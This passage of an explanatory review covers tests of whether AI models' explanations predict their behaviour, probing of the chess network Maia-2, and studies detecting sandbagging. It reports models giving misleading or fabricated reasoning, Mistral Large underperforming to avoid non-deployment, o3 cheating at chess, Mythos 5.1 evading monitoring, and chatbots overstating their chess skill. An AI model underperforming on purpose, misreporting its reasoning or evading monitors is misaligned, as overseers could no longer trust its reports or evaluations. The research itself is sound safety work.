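The starting point is the simple gain in accuracy that Hase and colleagues used. But a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points, so the paper divides the gain by the largest improvement possible:

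normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they didn't help. A negative value means the predictor did better without them.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The normalized gain is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors.

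The questions came from seven public datasets, and each had two possible answers. Three datasets were about heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The other four were about whether an employee would quit, whether a person earned more than $50,000, how a bank's marketing would turn out and which group of people a vehicle should hit. In most datasets, the second question was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. The researchers preferred real records because invented changes can produce cases that make no medical sense.

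The study used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five smaller or cheaper models acted as predictors.

### How much the explanations helped

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

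| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

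Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models' explanations were not consistently more useful. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason helped only slightly, and for GPT-5.2 it made no clear difference. The Qwen models' explanations for the user helped the predictors more than their chains of thought did, although the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722.

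The gain also depends on which model is predicting. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, accuracy rose by 11.9 points, from 65.0% to 76.9%. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, it rose by only 4.8 points, from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains when the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, at about 34% and 23%. A still stronger predictor might benefit even less from the explanations, or it might use information in them that these five predictors did not.

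The predictors predicted too often that the model would change its answer, and part of the improvement came from correcting this. When the model kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The explanation may have helped the predictor identify which features mattered, or it may just have made the first answer look more settled.

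To test whether any plausible explanation would work as well, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced higher normalized gains in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

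Mayne and colleagues emphasize that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, which they take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. They add that this knowledge needn't come from introspection, because a model could have learned facts about its own behavior during training. But other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to an outsider, probably because different models weigh the same features in similar ways.

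### When every predictor was wrong

In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The explanation never mentioned gender. Under that principle, it should also have continued straight when the genders were swapped, but it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

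*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. It lists the rate of such explanations for ten models, ranging from 5.8% to 15.1%. The label is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

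Randomness also causes some of the errors, since a model may answer the same question differently on another run. The researchers repeated the questions to estimate the highest normalized gain that any explanation could achieve, which was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness can't explain most of the shortfall.

The researchers also checked which changes to the questions were associated with highly misleading explanations. In the breast cancer questions, these explanations were 1.83 times as common when the change involved radiation therapy. In the income questions, changing race, sex or age made almost no difference to how common they were. This suggests that misleading explanations came more often from a model's difficulty in describing how it used a feature than from hidden prejudice, although the vehicle dilemma shows that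 both can happen.

The averages also include poor results on some subjects. The average normalized gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions considerably worse (a gain of −30.4%).

### Checking newer models in 2026

Two Anthropic system cards from 2026 report evidence related to faithful reasoning, though neither lists a section on it in its table of contents. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic ran an automated review of summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident answer that the model's reasoning didn't support.

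In one example, Opus 5 was solving a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it guessed B because that was the "typical answer" to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals on the faces consistent, though its reasoning contained no such analysis. In another example, the model repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explaining the change. These examples don't show how common the problem is. Comparing what the model tells the user with its written reasoning also assumes that the reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

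Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how well the model can control what appears in its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested, both at this and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats the result as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep something out of its reasoning when asked, the absence of a hint from that reasoning is weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

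Other researchers have begun to run prediction tests on behavior that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that searches for odd behavior in real conversations, edits the prompts and measures what changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When the system renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

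Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. They gave it a transcript of the behavior and, in some runs, one of three tools for describing the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions often included both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

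They also found that some behavior in reasoning models was hard to predict, even from a visible chain of thought. They cite a warning by Hase and Potts (2026) about relying on hints. That paper's method improved results by 35 percentage points in a test with planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### The knight position with one piece moved

None of these studies used chess. The following shows how the test could work in the knight position from the first section, but it is an illustration, not a reported experiment. Suppose a model plays Ne7+ and explains, "The knight attacks the king and the rook, so White wins the rook." An observer has to predict whether it will play Ne7+ again after one of these changes:

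- **Black's rook moves from c8 to b8:** `1r4k1/5ppp/8/3N4/8/8/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1`. The fork is gone but Black still threatens mate, so a model that played Ne7+ for the fork should now choose something else, such as h3.
- **Black's pawn moves from h7 to h6:** `2r3k1/5pp1/7p/3N4/8/8/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1`. Black's king can now also go to h7, but White still wins the rook. The model should play Ne7+ again.
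- **White's pawn moves from h2 to h3:** `2r3k1/5ppp/8/3N4/8/7P/5PP1/6K1 w - - 0 1`. The fork remains, but Rc1+ is no longer mate because White's king can go to h2. The model should still play Ne7+.

The third change, putting White's pawn on h3, separates two possible reasons for Ne7+, winning the rook and stopping the mate. With the rook on b8 the move does neither, and with Black's pawn on h6 it still does both. With White's pawn on h3 the move still wins the rook, but there is no mate to stop, so a model that had played Ne7+ only to stop the mate would no longer have a reason to play it.

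The table compares the predictions with the moves of the two invented programs from the first section.

| Change | Prediction from the explanation | Search program | Alphabetical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's rook to b8 | Another move | Another move | Ne7+ |
| Black's pawn to h6 | Ne7+ | Ne7+ | Ne7+ |
| White's pawn to h3 | Ne7+ | Ne7+ | Ne7+ |

An observer who knows little about chess might expect the same move every time when given no explanation. For the search program, this observer is right in two cases out of three without the explanation and in all three with it. The normalized gain is (1 − 2/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1, the highest possible. For the alphabetical program, the observer is right in all three cases without the explanation and in only two with it. The simple gain is −1/3, which correctly shows that the explanation is misleading. The normalized gain is undefined because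 its denominator is zero. A larger set of positions would normally avoid this.

A grandmaster in the beginner's place would see Ne7+ in the original position, assume that the program saw the fork, and predict all three of the search program's moves without the explanation. The explanation's gain would then be zero, even though it is faithful. A low gain in chess could therefore mean either that the explanations are poor or that the observer didn't need them.

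The observer's instructions matter too. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses the normalized gain on multiple-choice questions, tells the observer to predict the other model's answer, even if the observer thinks another answer is correct. Without such an instruction, an observer that is strong at chess might just name the best move in each altered position. It also seems fairer to ask the observer whether the model will repeat Ne7+ than to ask for the model's exact move, because the explanation doesn't indicate whether the model would prefer h3 or g3 once the fork is gone.

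A language model's moves can vary between runs, so a researcher would need to try each position many times. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses to each prompt, and count an edit as changing a behavior only if the behavior's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points. A model could choose Ne7+ for the fork, then misread the altered board and play it again with the rook on b8. Its explanation of the first move would be faithful, but the prediction based on it would fail. Asking the model which piece is on b8 would help identify such cases.

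Finding enough good test positions could also be difficult. A medical dataset contains many pairs of patients who differ in only one or two features, but pairs of real chess positions that differ by one piece are probably much rarer outside the opening. Researchers would have to alter positions themselves, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela, and check with an engine that each change affects only the reason they want to test.

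### Predicting a move without knowing its cause

An explanation can predict a model's behavior without describing what causes it. For example, a program could store a good move for each of a million positions, including all four versions of the knight position, and play by looking up the current one. If its programmer attached the sentence about the fork, an observer could use that sentence to predict the program's move in all three altered versions, even though the program never checks what the knight attacks.

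Testing more positions can help expose a false explanation. If a program looks up its moves in a list but explains them by citing a fork, that explanation will stop predicting its moves in positions that aren't on the list. Each new way of altering the positions makes it harder for a false explanation to keep predicting the program's moves. With a language model, though, researchers usually don't know which positions it saw in training, so they can't be sure that a test position is new to it.

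*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also replies by comparing explanations to the simple formulas that researchers fit to a complicated model's behavior around a particular input. Such a formula doesn't reproduce the model's computation, but people find it useful because it predicts how the model will treat similar cases. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly adopt this more modest aim. They use "explanation" to mean a claim about behavior that experiments can test, not an account of the model's internal computation.

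That may be enough for a chess player who wants to know when to rely on a model's advice, but it is a weaker test of whether the model's stated reason was its real one. A high gain makes some false explanations unlikely, including the alphabetical program's. Choosing between the remaining explanations requires evidence from inside the network, such as the patching experiments on Leela.

The gain also doesn't show whether the model used the written explanation to reach its answer. Mayne and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside. They expect future models to do more of their reasoning in a single forward pass, so explanations will less often help produce the answer. An explanation written afterwards could still describe the decision accurately, and they want a measure that credits it when it does.

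The models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had no obvious incentive to mislead their observers, and the paper leaves open whether its results would carry over to models that have one. Because the gain in prediction accuracy is an average, a model could score well by explaining thousands of ordinary decisions accurately, even if it gave a false reason for the few that mattered most.

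## Maia-2 and the detection of play below full strength

A faithful explanation of a move doesn't show that the move was the best the system could find. To check that, researchers have to see what the system does under other conditions, which is why the first section separated three readings of "I played my best". Maia-2 is convenient to study because one change to its input can switch the same network between novice and expert play.

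### One network for players of many ratings

Maia-2 predicts the move that a human of a given rating would play, including the mistakes, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Maia-2* that it picks the human's actual move about 53% of the time on average. The versions of Stockfish and Leela that they tested did so between 38% and 45% of the time.

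*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the first Maia, found that the usual ways of weakening engines don't reproduce play at particular human levels. The first Maia used a separate network for each rating band, so it could predict the right move at one rating, a terrible one at the next and the right one again after that. In a random sample of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of cases, compared with 27% for Maia-2.

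Maia-2 receives the position and each player's rating band, one of 11 ranging from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The early layers process only the board. The ratings enter afterwards, in two blocks of layers, and affect how the network combines the features it has extracted from the board. The last layer, the policy head, turns 1,024 activations into a score for each move and is the same for every rating.

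Suppose Maia-2 finds the best move when set to 2000 and blunders in the same position when set below 1100. Jiao and colleagues considered two explanations. At the low setting, the network may not register what matters in the position, or it may register it and still play the bad move.

### Positions where the rating decides the move

To compare these explanations, Jiao and colleagues needed positions where the setting makes a clear difference. They ran Maia-2 at all 11 settings on Lichess positions that already had Stockfish evaluations. They kept about 2.28 million positions where Maia-2 chose an inferior move at the low settings, switched to Stockfish's best move at some higher setting and never switched back.

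They then kept only the positions where the move at the lowest setting was a blunder, which left 1,147,280. They define a blunder as a move that loses more than 10 percentage points in winning chances compared with the best move.

In each of these positions, the board and the network's weights stay the same and only the rating changes, so the rating must cause the difference in play. The researchers chose only positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at its highest setting, so the accuracy figures that follow apply to these positions and not to Maia-2's play in general.

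### The low settings still register the threats

The researchers drew up 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can calculate from the board. Of these, 128 concern individual squares. One, for example, is true if the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Another four are about the safety of kings and queens, 17 about forks and pins, and 23 about longer-lasting features such as open files. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's move at the low settings failed to deal with at least one concept that its move at the high settings dealt with. A typical failure might be leaving an attacked piece where it stood.

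They then trained linear probes, like those used on AlphaZero, to read each concept from Maia-2's activations. Each probe saw equal numbers of positions with and without its concept, so guessing would score 50%. The average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly depended on the rating. Its standard deviation across the 11 settings, averaged over the concepts, was 0.57 percentage points.

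Probes trained at one rating setting also worked at the others. Those trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest, and those trained at the lowest were about 94.5% accurate at the highest. The rating therefore has only a slight effect on how the network stores these concepts.

This is good evidence that Maia-2 still represents which pieces are under attack when it plays like a novice. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because all 172 concepts follow directly from the board, which the network processes before the rating has any effect. The AlphaZero study compared its probes with probes trained on the raw input, but Jiao and colleagues report no such comparison.

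The list also leaves out anything that depends on future moves. In the first section's knight position, it would include Black's control of the open c-file but not the fork, which exists only after Ne7+. Jiao and colleagues leave planning concepts for future research. The original *Maia-2* paper found that at least one broader judgment, the overall evaluation of the position, does vary with the rating. So at low settings, Maia-2 may encode less information about some things that matter a great deal in chess.

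### Better moves from the same activations

If the activations at the low settings contain what a good move requires, a different last layer might be able to use it. Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only the policy head, which contains 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with the concept and the move at the lowest setting didn't. Each head learned to give the best move at all 11 settings, and the researchers tested it on new positions.

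They also tried *steering*, which leaves Maia-2's weights unchanged. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one position. They found the features most closely associated with a concept, made them 2 to 20 times as strong, and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

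The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features | Concept features | New policy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new heads almost removed the difference between the settings, and steering removed part of it. At the settings where Maia-2 had chosen a wrong move, 52.5% of its moves were blunders. Steering reduced this to 32.1%, and the new heads reduced it to 8.0%. Steering changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it seems to have changed how the network used the concepts more than whether it represented them.

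### Does retraining reveal a skill or teach one?

The obvious objection is that the new heads were trained on the right answers, so they may do better because they learned something new during that training.

Jiao and colleagues tested this by training the heads only on activations from the highest setting, where Maia-2 already finds the best move, and then using them at the lower settings. Accuracy in the lowest band still rose to 80.0%, compared with 82.8% for heads trained on every setting. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on training the heads to correct a novice's activations.

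They also checked whether the heads had simply become better at chess overall. On positions chosen for other concepts, each head did worse on average than the original in every band but the lowest. They conclude that each head makes better use of one concept but does not play better overall.

That second result also suggests a limit to the first. A head trained on positions with an attacked knight may have learned a rule such as "move the attacked knight", and the researchers decide when the rule applies by choosing the positions. This is a big hint, much like labeling a chess puzzle "fork". The experiment shows that the activations at the low settings contain enough information for a much better move, but not that the network could have picked out the relevant concept without help. Training the same heads on a network with random weights would show how much of the 80.0% came from training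 the heads, but the paper reports no such test.

Steering is less open to this objection because it involves no training on moves. However, the researchers chose the number of features and the steering strength that most often produced the best move on their training positions, and they had to specify which concept to strengthen.

The dispute over retraining matters for what information Maia-2 has at its low rating settings, but much less for whether its play at those settings is the best it can do. When the rating is raised, the same weights choose the best move in every one of these positions. Someone who saw only the novice games would underestimate the network, so weak moves don't show that a system can't play better.

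Jiao and colleagues recommend testing models under varied conditions for this reason. For a language model, that would include different instructions, roles and prompts. They add that their results don't show that language models adapt their skill in the same way, or that a weak answer indicates deliberate concealment.

Maia-2 plays a beginner's moves because someone has entered a beginner's rating, which anyone with access to the input can see. It doesn't describe its effort in words, and it has no motive to hide its strength. When a language model performs weakly, however, the cause may be hidden.

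### Measuring a shortfall from an unknown maximum

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines *sandbagging* as a model doing meaningfully worse on a test than it can because the model or its developers deliberately caused it to. Companies and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could be released with too few.

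*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is a shortfall from the model's real ability, which may be unknown. Researchers therefore test their detection methods on models whose ability they do know. Some tell an ordinary model to answer badly. Others train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then use the password to measure its real ability.

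### Adding noise to a model's weights

In 2024, random noise looked like a promising detector. Tice and colleagues added small random numbers to a model's weights and gave it the test again. Such changes normally make a model worse. But if something in the model is holding it back, the noise may disrupt that before it does much damage to the underlying skill, and the score may rise. They measured

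improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

If a chess model solved 40 of 100 puzzles normally and 70 with the most helpful noise, its ratio would be 70 / 40 = 1.75.

The researchers tried about 100 levels of noise with each of five random patterns and took the best result. With so many attempts, some will beat the original score by luck, so even an ordinary model can have a ratio slightly above 1. The ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming ones. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right for 96.2% of the models that were not in its training data.

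Most of these models had been told to answer incorrectly, but the case of Mistral Large was closer to the real concern. It was told to do as well as it could on 30 math problems, then read in a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. It solved 66.6% of the problems without noise, and all of them in two of the noisy versions. Without noise, its written reasoning often mentioned the need to stay below the threshold, but the reasoning of the two versions with perfect scores didn't.

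Tice and colleagues thought the effect was distinctive enough to use without an honest model for comparison. They warned that they had only one such case and that harder tests might give weaker results. A later study found that the warning was justified.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five language models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest, though two had harmless odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A blue team, not knowing which models were honest, had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which they underperformed.

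The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, computer security and tic-tac-toe. Cedar underperformed on many of them and Oak only on computer security. The blue team had a small trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. The team spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, when it could not train the models, and up to 80 on the second, when it could.

The table gives the blue team's final estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

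| Model | Actually sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team got only Oak right. It accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model it was confident in deploying. In the second phase, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but wrongly changed its mind about Oak. The team's estimates are probably more extreme than its real opinions, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

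Yew is the most instructive false alarm. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the blue team's own trusted model, with extra layers that did nothing. These made it look like a much larger model, so the team expected more of it and treated its ordinary mistakes as suspicious, though it was performing as well as it could. Maia-2 shows that weak play may hide a stronger player, but a chess player could make the same error as the blue team by assuming that any large language model must see Ne7+ and is only pretending not to.

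### Reading, prompting and asking

The blue team relied heavily on reading the models' answers, partly with the help of other language models. This had worked fairly well in a practice game, where one sandbagger made obviously intentional mistakes. In the main game, the team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers. An automated reader flagged Baobab as a sandbagger, partly because its score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to half.

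Changing the prompt didn't distinguish the sandbaggers from the honest models either. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and also gave the models worked examples. They expected the sandbaggers to improve more than the honest models, but some honest models improved more than Cedar. Different prompts helped different models, so the trusted model's improvement was a misleading baseline for the others. Ordinary models can also improve a lot with a better prompt, as o4-mini did in the first section, so a large gain doesn't show that a model is sandbagging.

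Asking the models whether they were sandbagging worked no better, because the sandbagging models were no more likely than the honest ones to say they were. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that honest models sometimes confess to sandbagging. When asked 11 yes-or-no questions about it, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 3 of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 6, while Gemma 3 27B and both versions of gpt-oss made no false confessions. A "yes" from either Llama model would therefore be poor evidence of sandbagging.

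### Probes for deception

Linear probes were the best method in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The team trained the probes to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. The scores were lower when Cedar received its password, as they should be if the probes detect sandbagging.

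The probes also gave false alarms. Baobab's frequent double negatives set them off, and Taylor and colleagues found no clean way to correct for this. The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The result in tic-tac-toe, the only board game in the study, was puzzling because the probes tended to score Cedar as more deceptive in games it played correctly than in games where it blundered. A probe for sandbagging in chess would need checking on individual moves before anyone relied on it.

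After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features in both sandbaggers, including ones related to errors and hedging. But one of the strongest features in the original Llama 3.3 70B, an honest model, was related to refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. The researchers could not agree on how much this method would have helped the blue team.

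*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a strong warning signal from the activations of a Gemma 2 model that underperformed on multiple-choice questions. The method didn't require anyone to read samples of the model's answers. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single sandbagging model, and the auditing game showed that much depends on how often a method raises false alarms on honest models.

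### One correct example

The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to the test, written by a stronger model. This restored both sandbaggers' performance on the tests where they had been holding back, and the blue team used it to catch Cedar. The team ran out of time to try it on the security test, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

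Using this training to detect hidden ability has the same problem as retraining Maia-2, because a model that improves may have learned something new. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on the science questions, so it remained under suspicion. Oak gained much more on the security test from training than the 13 points it gained from its password, so either the training taught it something or the password didn't bring out everything it could do.

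Tic-tac-toe illustrates the difference between teaching a skill and revealing one. After training on one winning game, most models won or drew nearly every time. Their opponent always gave the same replies, so a model could repeat the example's moves without understanding the game. A chess test against an engine that always plays the same way would have the same flaw. Puzzles would be safer if the test positions differed enough from the example.

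Training a model on one test and trying it on another didn't solve the problem. Cedar, which underperformed broadly, improved on most tests after seeing an example from a different test, but Oak's performance on the security test didn't change. The trusted model also improved on tests it hadn't trained on, so these gains didn't prove sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden abilities in earlier studies, didn't raise either sandbagger's scores.

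The researchers also repeated the noise experiment after the game. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where they weren't, a difference that was statistically significant but small and inconsistent. Models that the researchers had simply told to do badly typically had ratios of around 2, so the 2024 results seem to have come partly from easier cases.

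Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be more practical to remove sandbagging than to detect it. For learning what a model can do, it doesn't matter whether training overcomes deliberate underperformance or just brings out an ability that earlier prompts missed. Training on correct examples is also the most widely used way of bringing out hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But a high score after training doesn't show whether the model was trying its best before, so it can't confirm or refute a claim that it was.

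Chess suits this approach because an engine can supply correct moves for any number of positions. For an open-ended task such as research, good examples may not exist. Reinforcement learning can be used instead if somebody can judge the results, but if the model consistently avoided good answers, there would be none to reinforce. In principle, a model might also perform well whenever it recognized that it was in training and still underperform elsewhere.

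The auditing game had only ten models, including those in the practice game, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. The red team also trained them directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore to full strength than one that decides for itself to hold back. But a model that decides for itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

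*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether reasoning of that kind causes the wrong answers. The researchers took 2,419 answers in which GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B had underperformed, and replaced the written reasoning with reasoning from a control condition. If the original text expressed an intention to underperform and the new text restored the correct answer, they counted the intention as a cause of the failure. They conclude that explicit reasoning about being evaluated led the models to choose wrong answers. A similar experiment would help with the Best Move and Best Line chess models. However, the replacement text may itself have led to the right answer, so the test is stronger evidence that the answer depended on the written reasoning than that it depended on the stated intention.

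### Sandbagging or following instructions?

Even a detector that works perfectly on models that researchers have made to underperform also does not show that any model underperforms unprompted. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on scheming AI, including sandbagging, often blurs this distinction. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers lived with the animals and reported impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed his recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

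Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about a well-known 2024 study of sandbagging. In that study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They warned governments and developers about sandbagging, but their results fit the more ordinary explanation that models tend to follow instructions. Most of the models in the noise experiments were also following instructions or had been trained to underperform.

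The case of Mistral Large is stronger because nobody told it to do badly and there was a matching control, in which the developer's note said that the model would not be deployed if it did *poorly*. The comparison shows that the note's content mattered, not just its presence. But Summerfield and colleagues would still ask whether the model was protecting its own deployment or had taken the note as a hint about what the developers wanted. They suggest testing such conflicts with harmless cover stories. In chess, a researcher could tell a model to win and then let it read that its opponent is a child who would love to beat a computer. If the model played as badly as one warned about deployment, self-protection would not be needed to explain either result.

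This criticism weakens the auditing game less, because Taylor and colleagues don't claim that Cedar or Oak decided to hold back. They made the models underperform to test the detectors, and they accept that the models may have no conception of themselves as sandbagging. Their results concern whether an auditor could notice underperformance, not how common it is.

Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a report on language models that cheated at chess against Stockfish. They accept the evidence about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. But the report also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse the engine. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model might simply have played a bad move.

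## What chatbots claim about how well they played

Sandbagging makes a system look weaker than it is, but a chatbot can also claim to play better than it does. Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, collected some well-known examples in the summer of 2025, when he challenged three chatbots to play Video Chess, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 games console.

### Two losses and a withdrawal

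Video Chess fits into four kilobytes and looks only one or two moves ahead. Caruso ran it in an emulator. Almost everything known about the games comes from Caruso himself, mainly from his LinkedIn posts, which news sites quoted.

The first match began with a conversation with ChatGPT about the history of chess programs. According to the post quoted in PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS*, ChatGPT asked for the game, claimed it would easily win and offered to teach Caruso strategy along the way. Against the beginner level, it confused rooks with bishops, missed pawn forks and tried to move pieces the Atari had already captured. Caruso spent 90 minutes stopping it from making awful moves and correcting its account of the board, several times per turn. ChatGPT eventually conceded.

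During the game, ChatGPT blamed its mistakes on the Atari's piece icons, which it called too abstract to recognize. It played no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation. The switch was a reasonable but imperfect test of the excuse, because the conversation probably already contained many wrong statements about the board that could still mislead the model. ChatGPT also kept promising to improve "if we just started over". A new conversation would at least have removed those statements, but *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (Tom's Hardware, 2025), which identifies the model as GPT-4o, reports that the Atari kept winning for as long as Caruso had the patience to continue.

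Caruso next tried Microsoft's Copilot against the Atari. In PC Gamer's *After conquering ChatGPT, Atari 2600 Video Chess destroys Microsoft Copilot*, he recalls Copilot saying it could think 10 to 15 moves ahead but would stick to 3 to 5 against such a weak opponent. When he told it that ChatGPT had lost track of the board, Copilot said it would "remember previous moves". It asked for a screenshot after every Atari move, and Caruso supplied them. By the seventh turn, Copilot had lost a knight, a bishop and two pawns for one pawn, and was telling Caruso to put its queen where the Atari's queen could take it.

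Copilot then lost track of the board and offered to reset it or carry on. It accurately wrote that the Atari had "bested me fair and square", but only after Caruso told it that it wasn't going to win and should concede.

Google's Gemini never played. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI backed out of a chess match* reports that Gemini described itself as closer to a modern chess engine than to a mere language model, and cited articles about the earlier matches as evidence that ordinary language models are bad at chess. Caruso replied that he had run those matches himself, and that the misplaced confidence of both chatbots had stood out. Gemini then wrote that it would "struggle immensely" and that canceling was the sensible decision.

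heise online's *Google's Gemini no longer wants to play chess* calls this wise, and puts it down to Gemini having been told that the other two had lost. In PC Gamer's account, though, Gemini already had those results and had used them to support its boast. The new information was Caruso's remark about misplaced confidence, which made it fairly clear what answer he expected. Gemini's second claim was probably closer to the truth, but it doesn't show that Gemini had assessed its own chess any better.

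### How much the Atari games prove

These stories are weak evidence about chatbots in general. One person ran all the conversations, and Futurism notes that there is no video of ChatGPT's defeat. The retellings also add errors. Hong's IBM article, *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, attributes Copilot's concession speech to Gemini, which hadn't played a move.

Hong also asked ChatGPT how it felt about losing to the Atari. It first answered as if the question were hypothetical. After Hong pasted a link to a news story, it summarized the match, including the 90 minutes, its confusion of rooks and bishops, and the concession. These details almost certainly came from the press, though a reader could mistake them for ChatGPT's recollection of its own game.

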